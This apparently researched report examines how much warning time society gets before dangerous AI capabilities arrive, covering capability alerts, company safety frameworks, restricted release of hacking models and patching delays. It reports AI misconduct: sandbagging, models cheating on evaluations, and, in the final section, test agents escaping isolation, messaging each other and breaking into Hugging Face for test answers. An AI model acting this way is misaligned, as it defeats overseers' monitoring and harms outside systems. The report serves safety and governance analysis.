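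Preparing the slowest steps in advance can shorten these times. Countries may refuse to limit their own AI unless they can check that rivals are doing the same, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which drew on 18 expert interviews. Researchers have not yet studied many of the practical questions in detail, so it is hard to judge what is feasible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that several imperfect methods could be effective together, and that having them could make an agreement more likely. Engineers can develop and test such methods before diplomats start negotiating.

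Governments can also remove small delays from their procedures. The US regulator held its advisory meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must give at least 15 days' public notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest shortening recognition lag by agreeing in advance on what marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Such changes require little money and would help at any speed of takeoff.

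A more contentious idea is to make takeoff last longer by starting it sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if developers find the easy software improvements now, AI will have fewer left to discover in a sudden burst, and the fastest period of takeoff will be less extreme. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a case for this combination that its writers found stronger than they had expected.

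A takeoff that starts earlier and lasts longer helps those who wait for it to begin before acting, but it can hurt those who are already preparing. Suppose takeoff would otherwise run from January 2032 to January 2034, and an earlier start makes it run from January 2029 to January 2033. Warning time doubles from two years to four, so a government that waits for takeoff to begin can now pass its law in time. But a research programme that began in January 2027 and needs six and a half years would have finished six months before the original takeoff ended, and now finishes six months after the new one ends. Starting sooner might also move the whole takeoff earlier without lengthening it, which would leave less time for everyone already preparing and no extra warning for those who wait.

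## Capability tests as advance warning

A slow takeoff gives useful warning only if somebody notices the early signs, and AI developers look for them by testing their own models. A company identifies a level of ability that could cause severe harm, such as being able to break into well-defended computers without human help. It sets an alert below that level, tests its models at intervals, and tries to have safeguards working before any model reaches the dangerous level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such thresholds among the features that 12 developers' policies share. Google DeepMind (2024) described the aim as testing often enough "that we have notice before that threshold is reached".

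The safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what it does, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Here, a developer is robust if these measures work before anyone can use the dangerous ability to cause severe harm, and before the model can cause such harm against its developer's wishes. Developers can postpone their own deadline by stopping training or delaying a release, but this doesn't delay the date when a competitor's model becomes dangerous.

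### How much warning an alert gives

Suppose a company could measure a dangerous ability as a single number that doubles at regular intervals. With A for the alert level, D for the dangerous level and T for the doubling time, the warning lasts

W = T × log₂(D/A)

If the company sets the alert at a quarter of the dangerous level, the ability has to double twice before it becomes dangerous, so the warning lasts two doubling times.

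The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but 89 days for the period since 2024. Anthropic's "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) gave a doubling time of roughly four months. The table compares the resulting warning times with the preparation time for a safeguard that takes a year to build.

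| Doubling time | Warning from an alert at a quarter of the dangerous level | The one-year safeguard is ready | Alert level that would give a year's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 2 months early | 30% of the dangerous level |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months late | 12.5% |
| 89 days | About 6 months | About 6 months late | About 6% |

These figures assume that the company notices on the day a model passes the alert level. If it tests every six months, the ability might pass that level the day after a test, which would shorten the warning by almost six months. A warning of 14 months would shrink to eight, and one of eight months would shrink to two. With a doubling time of 89 days, the alert would come a few days after the ability had become dangerous. Testing every three months would leave at least 11, five and three months of warning in the three cases.

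A lower alert level gives more warning but risks more wasted work if growth slows. An alert at 6% of the dangerous level gives a year's warning if the ability doubles every 89 days. If it doubles every seven months, the same alert comes about 29 months ahead, and the company may build safeguards for a kind of model it won't have for more than two years. It can limit the waste by designing the safeguards when the alert comes and building them later.

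### The limits of the measurements

Task length is a proxy for danger. A model that can finish a week of ordinary programming may be unable to break into a bank's computers, while one that is good at finding security flaws could do serious damage in an hour. Nobody has established which time horizon is dangerous. The 50% success rate used to measure time horizons is also a convention. An attacker whose model succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, if the failures don't expose the attack.

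METR's measurements also become unreliable when time horizons are long. To find a model's limit, testers need tasks that it often fails, and long tasks are expensive to prepare because skilled people have to do them first. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

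Those two figures differ by a factor of almost 25, or more than four and a half doublings. Suppose that a time horizon of 100 hours is dangerous and the alert is set at 25 hours. By the low figure, GPT-5.6 Sol hasn't reached the alert and is more than three doublings short of the dangerous level, while by the high figure it is already more than one doubling past that level. If the horizon doubles every four months, the gap between the figures is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress, more than twice the eight months of warning the alert was supposed to give.

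Tests of specific skills, such as the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tasks, measure dangerous abilities more directly, but models become too capable for these tests too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 100% on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far the model's ability exceeds the test. OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

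Contamination can trigger alarms too early by making a model look more dangerous than it is, but other errors delay them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer (Anthropic 2026). A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's remedy is to find a way around the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model could have scored. This only partly answers Yudkowsky's worry about AI that hides its abilities, since testers must first suspect that a model is holding back.

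### How the three companies' rules compare

The current rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are voluntary, and each company judges its own results. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
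| **Test interval** | No fixed interval for tests. A risk report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analysis for much more capable models | Before any release that might cross a threshold, and during development if forecasts justify it | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again if later versions improve enough to undermine the earlier assessment |
| **Safety margin** | No figure. The company dropped a sixfold buffer in 2024 | No figure. Work on safeguards starts when a model seems likely to cross a threshold | No figure. Alerts should flag a dangerous level that a model may reach before the next assessment |
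| **Required response** | Explain publicly why the benefits justify the risks. Delay only in certain competitive situations | At the "High" level, safeguards before release. At "Critical", safeguards during development too, and a halt until the company has specified what they must achieve | At the alert, a response plan. At the dangerous level, outside release only once the remaining risk is acceptable |

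Google DeepMind is the only one of the three that explicitly ties the alert level to the test interval. If faster progress makes the buffer too small, it may test more often or adjust the alert. It may also move the alert when a model has passed it but is still far from dangerous. This avoids needless alarms, but moving an alert from a quarter to half of the dangerous level leaves one doubling of warning instead of two. The alert has reportedly worked as intended at least once. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model passed Google's alert for hacking ability without reaching the critical level.

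Google DeepMind adds, however, that it may choose the specific safeguards only once a model reaches the dangerous level, because it can't always anticipate what future models will need. If one of those safeguards takes a year to build, choosing it that late means none of the warning time is spent building it. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind said that if safeguards weren't ready when a model triggered the alert, it would pause further deployment or development or take additional precautions, such as more precise tests. The current version requires safeguards against misuse before a model is released outside the company, but not before it is used internally or developed further. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the update an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

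Anthropic's experience shows why nobody publishes a numerical margin. Its original policy set a sixfold buffer, measured in effective computing power, between current models and a dangerous threshold. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, that buffer lasts about nine months. The 2024 revision called for new tests after each fourfold increase, which takes about seven months at that rate. A model just outside the buffer at one test would have been about two months from the threshold by the next.

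Anthropic never established that buffer in every area. In October 2024 it admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to do so, because existing techniques couldn't predict how much more computing power would make a model dangerous. It dropped the sixfold figure and extended the separate testing interval for improvements made after training from three months to six. Testing every three months had pushed staff to test often rather than thoroughly. A rushed test that underestimates a model by one doubling loses four months of warning at Anthropic's estimate of the pace, while the shorter interval gains at most three.

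The companies also differ in which abilities they test. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for hacking. Anthropic's policy does not, but it has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI and the automation of research. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes problems it could safely fix after they appear.

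For AI that speeds up AI research, some of the companies' signals would come very late. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is that a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, and that this continues for several months. In the accelerating loop described earlier, progress reaches five times its starting pace only about two months before the assumed point of no return, so those several months would end too late. OpenAI could act sooner on another of its signs, a superhuman AI researcher. Anthropic treats a doubled pace of progress as a signal if AI is plausibly a large part of the cause. In the same example, that doubling comes about seven and a half months before the point of no return.

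Anthropic is also finding this threshold harder to apply as its models improve. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a public commitment, described in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Under that rule, the company had to wait for the slowest safeguard before going ahead with a model, so a short warning would delay it but needn't endanger anyone.

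Anthropic removed the unconditional pledge in a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February. It reasoned that the danger to society depends on what all developers do collectively. It argued that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advanced, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

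Anthropic's current policy still requires a delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing but has not promised to. Anthropic also publishes safety goals in a roadmap, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that these are not hard commitments.

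Anthropic is right that a pause by one company has a limited effect. Suppose its safeguards will be six months late, and a competitor with no safeguards is two months behind. If Anthropic pauses for six months, the world has no unprotected model of this kind for the first two months, and one instead of two for the other four. That may still reduce the danger, especially if the paused model is the more capable one.

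Every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either of the two situations applies. It therefore thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide whether each leading developer's case for safety is adequate. Until such a system exists, an alarming test result leads to a delay only if the company's leaders choose one at the time, under commercial pressure. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

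### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI has already used its hacking thresholds. A model is rated High if it removes the main obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is rated Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

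OpenAI first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI confirmed that level on 1 September.

| Date | Finding | What OpenAI had ready | What was unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | First model treated as High | Safeguards for the High level, which its framework requires before release | A standard for safeguards at the Critical level |
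| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical for Astra | Monitoring for dangerous actions wherever Astra was working as an agent, including in training and tests | Isolated test environments, tighter network access and stronger protection of the weights |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Stronger refusals, monitoring that can stop the model, and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities | A new round of simulated attacks on the safeguards, and some small training runs still on hold |

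If the High designation was the alert, the warning lasted at most 208 days, slightly longer than two doublings at METR's fastest rate. The two levels aren't points on a numerical scale, so this doesn't show that hacking ability doubled twice. A safeguard that took a year to build would have been ready in February 2027, five months late, even if work had begun on the day of the designation.

The August announcement gave almost no warning of its own. OpenAI had tested a model that already existed, and it needed another 25 days of evaluation to confirm the level. Expert testers had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, Astra used previously unknown flaws to run commands on the host computer. It probably had much of this ability by 7 August, so the 25 days were closer to recognition lag than to warning time.

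OpenAI gained time by pausing work on Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements and delaying parts of the model's development and release. It had already paused some training after agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Some of the safeguards therefore need to be in place even to measure hacking ability. The delay was short partly because OpenAI was adding to defences that it had strengthened with every release since February. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs were then still waiting to move to more secure systems.

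By OpenAI's measurements, the safeguards had improved a great deal by September. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past the refusals, which is why OpenAI also relies on monitoring and restricted access. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. These results come from the company that wanted to release the model, and good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence if a model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic gives this possibility as one reason it can't guarantee the safety of future systems.

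Whether OpenAI kept to its own framework is less clear. The 2025 text required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what the safeguards must achieve, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted that the company hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI still described the update as future work, while smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. On 1 September, it said the safeguards had to stop malicious users and quickly contain unauthorised actions by the model. It also published test results, but didn't say what results would be good enough. OpenAI could have written a standard for Critical safeguards without any test results, and it had almost 16 months to do so between publishing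 the framework and the August announcement.

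## How long defenders have before hacking capabilities spread

A developer whose model is unusually good at hacking can withhold it from the public and let selected defenders use it first. They can then find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have anything as capable. This head start is a kind of warning time, which begins when the developer grants access and ends when others can get similar hacking ability without the developer's restrictions. Here, an organisation is robust if it has fixed the serious flaws that such a model could find in its systems, or can keep essential services running when someone exploits one.

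The clearest point of no return is the release of an equally capable open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Repairs made after the release still protect organisations that nobody has attacked yet, so starting late loses only part of the benefit.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it wouldn't make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one and some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix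 flaws in their own products and in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October it opened three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. A month later it released Mythos 5.2, which was better at finding flaws, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026). A newer restricted model gives defenders a head start on flaws that earlier models couldn't find, but it doesn't give them more time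 to prepare for what Mythos Preview could already do.

OpenAI has tended to restrict particular functions. In May it offered its security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. With GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical, it restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities and relied on refusals and monitoring for other users. More people can use a model released this way, but attackers can try to trick it, and Astra's refusals didn't stop every attempt in OpenAI's tests. Anthropic's approach in April avoided this risk by denying outsiders access, but most defenders couldn't use the model either.

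### How many flaws had been fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 97 of them, according to a post on an Openwall mailing list (2026). By 2 November, the totals had risen to 5,087 reported and 629 fixed, according to Anthropic (2026). Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. The number of unfixed reports rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. If Anthropic had then stopped reporting, maintainers would have needed nearly four years to clear the backlog at the same pace. Most of the 37,966 possible flaws on Anthropic's list had not reached a maintainer.

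An outside count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, is lower. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's own total rose by 208 in roughly the same period, from the 421 that Garrity had noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The ledger is probably incomplete, since Garrity found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic in public records. But outsiders can't reconcile the figures, and the security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

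People have to check each finding before anyone can fix it, and this has become the slowest step. Anthropic pays six security firms to check findings, and they had reviewed 6,376 by November. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and check them themselves, which removes the bottleneck at Anthropic by shifting the work to maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

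The backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests. Garrity compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Even so, an attacker may need only one of these serious flaws.

Companies have fixed their own code much faster. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Over three weeks, business customers used a publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their software. A company can assign engineers to a flaw as soon as it learns of it, whereas an outsider who finds one in a volunteer's project has to report it and wait.

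### How soon others catch up

In April tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. AISI also built simulated networks to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in six of ten attempts. It also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts.

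OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Anthropic had therefore lost much of its lead within weeks, although OpenAI also had safeguards. Both companies' results probably overstate what the models could do to a well-protected company, because nobody was defending the simulated networks and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

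In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether their results are part of a new, faster trend.

For open models, the usual measure is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that performs about as well. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI put the average at four months since January 2026, across all kinds of abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models on hacking alone. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model from February, but on simulated networks it only matched one from November 2025. DeepSeek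 V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the networks. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI calls this gap "preparation time" for defenders. In this report's terms it is warning time, and it doesn't measure how long the preparations take.

If open models match Mythos Preview four to seven months after 7 April, they will do so between early August and early November 2026. But AISI measured that lag on models from before the April jump, and says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If closed models in general had stayed on that trend, they would have reached its level in November 2026, and open models would follow four to seven months later, between March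 and June 2027. That would give defenders a head start of 11 to 14 months, or less if the April jump marked the start of a faster trend.

Developers' own forecasts are similar. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months and thought some might release them without safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 16 October that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. Even measured from that day, the lag puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of mid-March to mid-April, so it doesn't show that open models had caught up with Mythos Preview.

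The lag also determines how much better defenders' tools will be than attackers' when the head start ends. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, closed models will then handle tasks 1.8 times as long as open models can with a four-month lag, and 2.8 times as long with a seven-month lag. If it doubles every eight months, those figures fall to 1.4 and 1.8. Faster progress therefore helps only the defenders who have access to the newest models.

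So far, attackers have made little visible use of AI. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports that the security company Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. Garrity found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. This could mean that people exaggerated the danger, or that the restrictions worked and the head start had not yet ended. The right response depends on which explanation is correct, but we would expect the same figures under either one until a comparable open model exists.

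### How long organisations take to install fixes

A fix protects an organisation only after the organisation installs it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* gives a median time to patch of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days for others, based on data from before Mythos Preview. Suppose that the model finds a flaw on the first day of the head start, that checking and reporting it takes 30 days, and that the maintainer fixes it in two weeks, which was Anthropic's average in May for serious flaws. After another 107 days, half of the organisations have installed the fix and the other half are still exposed. The total is 151 days, or about five months, which is longer than a four-month head start but shorter than a seven-month one.

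These averages hide very large differences. The security company Detectify measured the share of serious flaws in internet-facing systems that its customers fixed within 90 days of detection, according to Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026). If a group fixes a share p in the first 90 days and continues to fix the same share of the remainder every 90 days, the share fixed after d days is

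1 − (1 − p)^(d/90)

The table applies this to three possible head starts. Its first row shows how quickly websites received a fix for one serious flaw in PHP, a programming language many of them use. The data come from IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't*.

| Group | Measured | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
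| Websites whose hosting company installs updates | 96% in 2 days | At least 96% | At least 96% | At least 96% |
| Technology companies | 37% in 90 days | 47% | 67% | 89% |
| Finance | 31% in 90 days | 39% | 58% | 82% |
| Manufacturers | 24% in 90 days | 31% | 48% | 73% |
| Public bodies | 8% in 90 days | 11% | 19% | 34% |

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that Mythos Preview finds every flaw on the first day and that a fix already exists. It also assumes that flaws are fixed at a steady pace, though the ones that stay open longest tend to be the hardest to fix. An organisation that starts with ten serious flaws and fixes 67% of them still has about three.

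How long a fix takes to be installed depends mostly on who installs it. On rented cloud servers where each owner is responsible for updates, only 13% of the websites that IPinfo tracked showed the PHP fix after two days, and 23% after two weeks. (Some may have installed it without changing the version number that IPinfo could see.) SC Media's *Critical ServiceNow AI flaw exploited days after patch release* reports that ServiceNow, which sells business software, fixed a critical flaw on its own cloud within 24 hours, while many customers who run the software on their own computers take weeks.

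Hospitals and industrial equipment are harder to assess because Detectify doesn't give a separate figure for hospitals, and its figure for manufacturers covers internet-facing systems, not factory machines. But its chief executive attributes the slow pace of public bodies to old equipment, long purchasing procedures and systems that are hard to take offline, all common in hospitals. A hospital may also have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve an update.

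Owners of industrial equipment can sometimes protect it quickly without fixing it. In October 2026, attackers tampered with refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets. Within about four weeks, the number of one brand's control panels in France that IPinfo could reach from the internet had fallen by 90%, from 1,324 to 131, because owners had disconnected them rather than updating them. Disconnecting a refrigerator's control panel is an easy and effective defence, but a hospital that needs to send scans between departments has fewer systems it can disconnect.

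Slow organisations also face a much shorter deadline. Once a fix is public, attackers can use it to work out what was wrong, even without Mythos Preview. For the serious flaws that Rapid7 saw attackers start exploiting that quarter, exploitation began an average of three days after disclosure. The US government confirmed attacks on the PHP flaw five days after the fix came out. Once somebody fixes a flaw that might have stayed hidden for another six months, an organisation can have less than a week to install the fix. The head start still makes the world safer if enough people install the fix, but the slowest organisations may be in more danger for a while.

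The number of fixes is growing too. More than 17,000 new flaws appeared in the US national database in each of October and November, about four times the monthly average for 2025. If a hospital's technicians can install only so many updates a week, its preparation time will get longer when it needs to get shorter. *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (Axios, 2026) reports that experts expect defenders to gain eventually from AI that fixes flaws by itself, but expect attackers to benefit first, with a gap of two to three years.

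### Preparing for the end of restricted access

Since the head start is too short for many organisations to fix their flaws, they also need ways to limit the harm from an attack. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues provide a framework for this. They describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps. For example, a company develops a model that is good at hacking, the model becomes available, a criminal uses it to attack a hospital, the hospital's computers stop working, and patients miss treatment. Restricted release acts on the second step. The other measures, which they call adaptation, take the model's availability as given and act later:

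- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, for instance through international agreements that help police to prosecute attackers abroad.
- Defence stops the attack from succeeding. Installing fixes is one form, and sharing information about attacks is another.
- Remedy reduces the damage after a successful attack, for instance with spare systems and plans for rapid repairs.

Suppose 100 criminals would use a capable model to attack hospitals, and each attack would do one unit of damage. A restriction that keeps the model from 90 of them reduces the damage from 100 to 10. Suppose also that avoidance deters a fifth of the attackers, defence stops half of the remaining attacks, and remedy halves the damage from those that succeed. Together these measures cut the damage by 80%, which brings it down to 2 while the restriction holds. When an open model ends the restriction, the damage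 rises to 20 with these measures and to 100 without them.

Bernardi and colleagues expect restriction to become less effective because training a model to a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. In 2020, the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs continued to fall tenfold every two years, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and thousands of organisations could afford it. Governments would have to supervise ever smaller developers, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. Some developers will release models without safeguards, and thieves might steal a restricted model's weights.

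Using the models is getting cheaper too. A long attempt at the simulated corporate network cost AISI about $85 with either of two Anthropic models. AISI estimated that the same amount of work by DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $1.19. The cheaper model didn't get as far, but an attacker could afford about 70 times as many attempts for the same money.

Restrictions on only the most capable models can last longer, because few companies can build those models at any given time. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their models in roughly this way. This approach gives defenders time to prepare for each new model's abilities, but it lets the previous generation's abilities spread.

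### Defenders without access

One objection to restricted release is that it leaves out most of the people who need protection. By June, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview or were due to receive it, but Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, those 200 are one in a thousand. The first partners were also mostly large technology companies, which already employ many of the best security engineers.

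Anthropic replies that its partners maintain software that everyone else uses. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, every hospital that uses the browser can install the fix without using the model. Anthropic also argued in June that no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release, so giving every defender access would have given attackers the same model on the same day. Defenders without access can still use public models, which find many of the simpler flaws.

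The reply is convincing for flaws in shared software, at least until good enough safeguards exist. It is weaker for software that an organisation wrote for itself, which no partner will examine, and it doesn't address the problem of installing fixes. Access to Mythos Preview wouldn't solve that problem either. A public body that fixes 8% of its serious flaws in 90 days already knows about the rest, and a better model would mainly find more flaws for it to fix.

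Such organisations need help installing fixes. IPinfo's data suggest that it works to have a provider install them, as the hosting companies did for PHP, or to set a deadline with consequences. In October, Google announced that Chrome would soon stop trusting a certificate used by 88% of the university web addresses IPinfo checked. A week later, only 9% still used it. By contrast, two weeks after fixes came out for serious flaws in Java and Ruby, almost none of the exposed servers had gone offline, though IPinfo couldn't see how many had installed the fixes.

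At the pace in the table, public bodies take about two years to fix half of their serious flaws. To reach that point by November 2026, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they would have had to start in November 2024. They could have prepared for flaws that nobody had found yet by turning on automatic updates, moving services to providers that install fixes, listing the equipment they own and rehearsing how to work without it. These steps help whichever flaw an attacker finds first.

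## How long responses took after the 2026 AI agent incidents

Developers restrict access to their best hacking models to keep criminals from using them, but a model can also do harm during the developer's own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI later published a timeline of the attack, which lets readers measure the recognition lag instead of assuming it. Here, a developer is robust if it can notice its agents exceeding their limits and stop them before they harm anyone outside the company.

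### The signals before the Hugging Face attack

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity in the company's own systems. The next day, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had carried out the attack, and it told the public on 21 July.

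Counted from 11 July, OpenAI took nine days to recognise what had happened. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signals. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives their dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission.
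- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down that day, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the day after.

If the May observation was strong enough to justify action, the warning time was 46 days and OpenAI took 55 days to recognise the danger. Counting from the June alert, the warning time was 14 days and recognition took 23. Responders began stopping the tests on 19 July and had blocked all new runs by the next day, so the same decision on 27 June would have left almost two weeks to spare.

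On 5 July, OpenAI reacted within hours, but the repair didn't work. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet realise that agents were passing messages to one another, or why it mattered. They repaired the service the agents had broken into and then let the agents continue.

Signals look clearer in hindsight. Models often cheat on tests, and a company that stopped every test after any odd behaviour would do little testing. That may excuse OpenAI's response in May, when it had seen only rule-breaking. It is a weaker excuse for resuming the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over part of the company's infrastructure.

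### From containment to restart

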